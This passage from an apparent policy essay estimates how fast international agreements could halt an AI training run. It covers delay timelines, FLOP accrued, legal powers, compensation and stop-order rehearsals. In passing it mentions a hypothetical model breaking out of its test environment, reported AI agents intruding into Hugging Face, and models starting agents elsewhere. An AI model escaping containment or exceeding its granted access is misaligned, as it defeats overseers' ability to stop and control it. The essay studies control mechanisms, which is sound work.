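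| Coordinated pausing | Draft | Failed safety test | None | Other developers continue | Each company | Companies | None |
| Two-signature chip licence | Draft | A government withholds its signature | Licence expiry | Chips stop | Nobody | The chips | None |

None of the tested cases closely resembles halting a training run in a rival country. In the fastest cases, an authority gave orders to airlines or companies it already regulated. Snapback worked between rivals, but other states reimposed the sanctions from outside, and Iran did not have to stop anything for the sanctions to return.

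The Anthropic shutdown is the closest example in subject. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an Axios headline reporting that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The directive, issued under American law to an American company, barred only foreign nationals from the two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, in every country.

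### One stop order under four arrangements

Suppose a company in state B is training a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a frontier run, and would take 58 days with the chips in full use. After 20 days the model breaks out of its test environment, and state A wants the run stopped.

Every duration in the next table is an assumption. B may be slow, but it does not object, and its regulator already has the legal power to halt a run.

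| Step | No agreement | Consultation clause | Mirroring duty | Deemed consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (assumed) | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Notification (assumed) | 48 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| B's decision (assumed) | 30 days | 10 days | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Domestic legal order (assumed) | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | None needed |
| Compliance (assumed) | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
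| **From the event to the halt** | **33 days** | **11 days** | **46 hours** | **30 hours** |
| Share of the run completed by then | 92% | 54% | 38% | 37% |
| Verification after the halt (assumed) | 14 days | 14 days | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Some of these assumptions follow precedents. The ten days under a consultation clause are the MIRI draft's five days for clarification plus five for B to decide. Two hours is the deadline in several ship-boarding agreements, and six hours for the legal order is about what aviation regulators needed. The 30 days without an agreement are an optimistic guess, since Japan and the Netherlands took about five months to announce their decisions on chips. In the last column, a statute in B makes A's order binding on the company after two hours without an objection.

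Under these assumptions, a mirroring duty cuts the time to a halt from about a month to two days. Deemed consent saves another 16 hours, but that matters much less than having either mechanism in the first place.

The result changes if B has no law that lets anyone stop the run. Replacing the six hours with the 114 days that Japan spent on its chip rules, and adding the same wait under deemed consent, brings the four totals to 147, 125, 116 and 115 days. The run finishes 38 days after the breakout, so in every case it would be over before A could stop it, even with a binding promise from B.

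Detection is the other weak point. It takes up 24 of the 30 hours under deemed consent, and no clause about halting shortens it. Allowing one day for detection may be optimistic. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. If detection took four days, the mirroring duty would take 118 hours and deemed consent 102. If it took 44 days, the shortest estimate for the Australian health portal, the run would end before anyone knew of the problem.

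The ranking also depends on whether B is willing to comply. An unwilling B could prevent deemed consent by answering "no" within two hours, but under a mirroring duty it would have to break the agreement or deny that the trigger had occurred. If B still refused, A would be left with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Those are the usual remedies in the pessimistic case that Finke assumes, where no state can switch off another's chips.

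### What delay costs in computation

The harm done by a delay depends partly on how much training the cluster completes in the meantime. One H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them perform about 10^20. The second column of the table is this rate multiplied by the number of seconds in each delay. Training runs rarely keep every chip fully busy, so the table also includes totals at 40% use. It repeats both cases for a cluster ten times as large.

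| | 100,000 chips, full use | 100,000 chips, 40% use | One million chips, full use | One million chips, 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in 2 hours | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| FLOP in 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| FLOP in 5 days | 4.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| FLOP in 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
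| Time to the MIRI limit (10^24) | 2.8 hours | 6.9 hours | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Time for a frontier run (5 × 10^26) | 58 days | 145 days | 5.8 days | 14.5 days |

In an appendix to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues also calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 FLOP in about 10,000 seconds, the same 2.8 hours. They assume that the chips are busy only half the time, but this is offset by their use of 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind the usual 10^15 figure. A well-run cluster could therefore reach the table's "full use" rate with 8-bit training, and the MIRI draft would count all of those operations towards its limit.

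How quickly a stop order has to take effect depends on what the parties want to prevent. In five days, 100,000 chips at full use would perform 43 times the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, but less than 9% of the computation in a frontier run. If the parties want to keep every model below the limit, even a 24-hour deadline is far too long, and they have to refuse permission before the run starts. Five days may be tolerable if they want to interrupt a frontier run that has shown a danger halfway through.

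On a million chips, the same five days would produce 86% of a frontier training run, so a company could almost complete one while its government was writing a clarification. Even the 46 hours under the mirroring duty would be enough for a third of a run.

Better algorithms shorten the useful deadline too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a cluster that had needed a 58-day run could reach the same capability in about six and a half days. A treaty that set its deadlines in 2027 would need to shorten them regularly, which is harder than lowering a FLOP limit because officials and regulators would have to work faster.

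These figures count operations, which only roughly measure danger. Half a training run may produce a harmless model or one that is already dangerous. But measuring delay in FLOP gives negotiators a common way to compare a two-hour clause with a 30-day one.

### Stopping a model that already exists

A training run is comparatively easy to stop once a government has the power to do it, because the run needs thousands of chips working together in a known building and ends if the electricity is cut. A finished model is harder to stop because it is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and switching off the original machines does not affect the copy.

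Running the copy also takes much less hardware. Sixteen H100 chips have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, according to the MIRI draft, enough for a one-terabyte model. The draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored, so a thief could run the model without appearing on any register. At the rate in the appendix, those chips could also train the model further, reaching the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models in about 73 days.

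Inspectors would find it harder to police the use of AI models than their training. Scher and colleagues point out that training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables that let a data centre serve customers but not train models. There is no such physical difference between a harmless request to a model and a dangerous one. Leaving finished models out of an agreement would still be a serious gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts substantial danger from further training or use of existing models.

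Courts have faced a similar problem with information online. Perez explains that an order to delete a file binds one party and may leave copies with others. One response has been to direct orders at the few companies through which most people find information. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice required the search engine to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, even where a newspaper could lawfully keep the linked article online. The equivalent for AI would be an order to platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face. It would slow the spread of a dangerous model but could not recall copies already downloaded. Perez found no such order among the forty AI laws, standards and policies he examined.

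The difference between stopping and securing also matters for AI training runs, because a halted run leaves checkpoints behind. A 2013 railway disaster in Quebec illustrates the danger. A train carrying crude oil was standing on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes then slowly lost pressure because nothing was supplying them, and the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone. It rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped.

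Besides cutting off the electricity, an AI stop order should require the operator to disconnect the storage that holds the model's checkpoints from outside networks, record who has access to the checkpoints, and shut down any agents that the model has started elsewhere. Otherwise the operator could comply fully with the order in country B and resume from a checkpoint in a third country the next day.

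### Laws that were ready beforehand

The main similarity among the fast cases is that the authority already had the legal power to act, whether the case involved aircraft, terrorist content or sanctions on Iran. In the Anthropic case, the government used export-control powers not designed to stop AI models. The slow chip controls fit the same pattern, because Japan and the Netherlands still had to write their rules.

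Having a law already in place only partly explains the speed of the fast cases. The operators were also easy to identify and could comply within hours, and most of the governments were not stopping a national champion. But those advantages would have helped little if the governments had first had to draft a bill.

Few countries have such a law for AI. Perez's survey of forty instruments covers the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, along with international and company rules. Only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement to stop something, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Vietnam's 2025 law allocates responsibilities most completely. Under it, developers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can order a suspension themselves.

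South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no dedicated institution supports it. The EU requires a stop button in high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to press it. The US Congress has not passed a law for stopping AI systems. A June 2026 executive order mentions the risks of AI agents but does not specify who may order a halt.

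Most of these powers concern services and products that people already use. Probably none of them would let a regulator stop a company from training a model it had not yet offered to anyone. The American export-control directive has the same weakness, because it restricted who could access a model. If state B in the scenario were the United States in late 2026, the estimates that assume no ready law would be more realistic.

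A treaty alone does not fill this gap. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, a few days before it entered into force. Companies had no statute to obey until Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. The Commerce Department issued detailed regulations for industry in December 1999, almost seven years after signing. In the meantime, the United States was bound by the convention but could not fully carry out its duties at American chemical plants.

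Countries that agree in advance still need months to draft, vote and write regulations, but they do that work before the emergency. If negotiators signed an AI agreement in January 2027 and the national laws took 18 months, A could not rely on a two-day halt in B until July 2028, and the agreement would change very little for a run that started before then.

Negotiators could require each state to pass its law before the agreement takes effect for that state. This would prevent a state from joining without the power to keep its promises, but one slow legislature could delay everybody. It may be better to start with the national laws, which governments can pass without waiting for a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development an "Off Switch", and argues that people who disagree about whether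 to halt should still be able to agree on building one. The argument is sensible, but opponents may reasonably suspect that a government with an off switch will find reasons to use it.

Legal authority to stop a system also needs the technical means to do it. Perez tested this on 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, about 80% of which ended without anyone stopping the system. Legal or institutional authority was usually missing in cases of economic and social harm, while technical ability was more often missing in cases involving AI agents. These results are tentative because two language models coded the incidents and had to judge whether a stop would have been possible. They suggest that a statute should require companies to maintain a working way to stop their systems.

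### Drafting choices and their costs

A court in B could also undo a stop order that B's government had issued on time. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court suspended the ban, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The government then withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The court ruled that this was contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the first ruling covered only the first ban.

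The case suggests that a pause on a whole class of training runs, which the MIRI draft would allow, could be hard to defend. An order to stop one run, with evidence about that run, would be easier to defend than an order to stop every run that uses a similar method. But if all of those runs share the same danger, stopping them one at a time would be slower, because the regulator would have to justify each halt separately.

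#### A provisional stop with an expiry date

The simplest protection against a mistaken order is to make it temporary. A's order could stop the run for 72 hours and then lapse unless reviewers extended it. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a 72-hour stop would cost the operator $14.4 million in idle hardware, and a 14-day stop would cost about $67 million.

The risk for A is that the order lapses and a dangerous run resumes before the reviewers finish, since tests of a model can take weeks. A would then be tempted to reissue the order, as the American government did with its drilling ban, so the agreement would have to require new evidence for a second order.

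Aviation regulators lift a grounding when a condition is met, rather than on a set date. When they grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires, airlines could fly it again only after modifying the battery system. Anthropic's models returned in a similar way, after the company trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the known bypass. Full access resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. A workable compromise would set an early expiry date for the first stop, when the evidence is weakest, and a stated condition for lifting any longer one. A condition protects people better than an expiry date, but a company could remain stopped indefinitely if nobody knew how to meet it.

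#### Review after the halt

As with removal orders for terrorist content, the review should take place after the order takes effect, while the machines are off. This is unfair to the company in that it suffers a loss before anyone hears its side. A would also have to show its evidence to outsiders within days, which might reveal an intelligence source, so governments may prefer to stay silent.

The parties would need to choose the reviewers in advance, including people who can test a frontier model, and pay them even in years without an order. They would also have to decide how much proof the reviewers should require. Few early warnings will succeed if A must prove that the model is dangerous, but orders will stop some safe runs if A needs only a reasonable suspicion, as in the ship-boarding agreements.

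#### Compensation for wrongful orders

Country A could owe the company compensation if reviewers found that A had no reasonable grounds for the stop order. This would discourage A from issuing orders carelessly, out of self-interest, or as leverage in other disputes. It would also give Country B's government an answer to a company that complained about foreign interference.

It is hard to decide which losses a state should compensate when it issues a stop order. Idle chips are easy to price, but a laboratory may care more about losing its lead over a competitor. Losses can also spread widely, as the drilling ban shows. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A state that had to cover every such loss would hardly ever issue an order. Limiting compensation to the cost of the idle hardware would make it predictable,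 but the company would bear the rest of its loss. The risk of paying $67 million would be trivial for the United States or China but could deter a small country from reporting a real danger. A common fund could pay on behalf of small countries, but they would then have less reason to avoid issuing unwarranted orders.

#### Named contact points

In the scenario, an agreement cuts notification from 48 hours to two because someone in B is always on duty to receive the message. Filling one desk around the clock takes about five full-time officials, before allowing for holidays and illness. They need security clearances, a way to confirm that a message is genuine, and the authority to wake the person who can sign an order. None of this is expensive for a government, but an official with real authority can also make a serious mistake at night.

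The contact point must acknowledge each message it receives. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train at Holland Park station pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them that the driver had received it, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A government that gets no reply to a stop order may similarly turn to sanctions, or something worse, while the other side is dealing with the problem.

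The parties should also agree on what happens if communication fails after a stop order has arrived. The Metropolitan Railway in London had a rule for this in 1898. Its staff put small explosive charges on the rails to warn drivers of an obstruction. A driver who heard an explosion had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a sign of danger. Under a similar rule in an AI agreement, a stopped run would stay off while communication was down. Anyone able to cut the communication link could then prolong the halt, so the parties would need a second channel.

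#### Rehearsals

A legal power and a working switch are not enough if people do not use them. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Passengers went past him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button that anyone was allowed to use. An employee finally stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

Officials who have practised a halt are more likely to order one in time. A rehearsal that stopped all 100,000 chips for two hours would cost about $400,000 in idle hardware at the same assumed price, plus the staff time to restart the run. Stopping 1,000 chips for two hours would cost $4,000, but it would not show whether a large cluster shuts down cleanly or its checkpoints survive. A sensible programme might test the messages and signatures every few months and a whole cluster once a year, ideally between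 training runs. Each drill would also let foreign officials see how B's laboratories protect and control their machines, so B would probably insist on rehearsing part of the procedure without those officials present.
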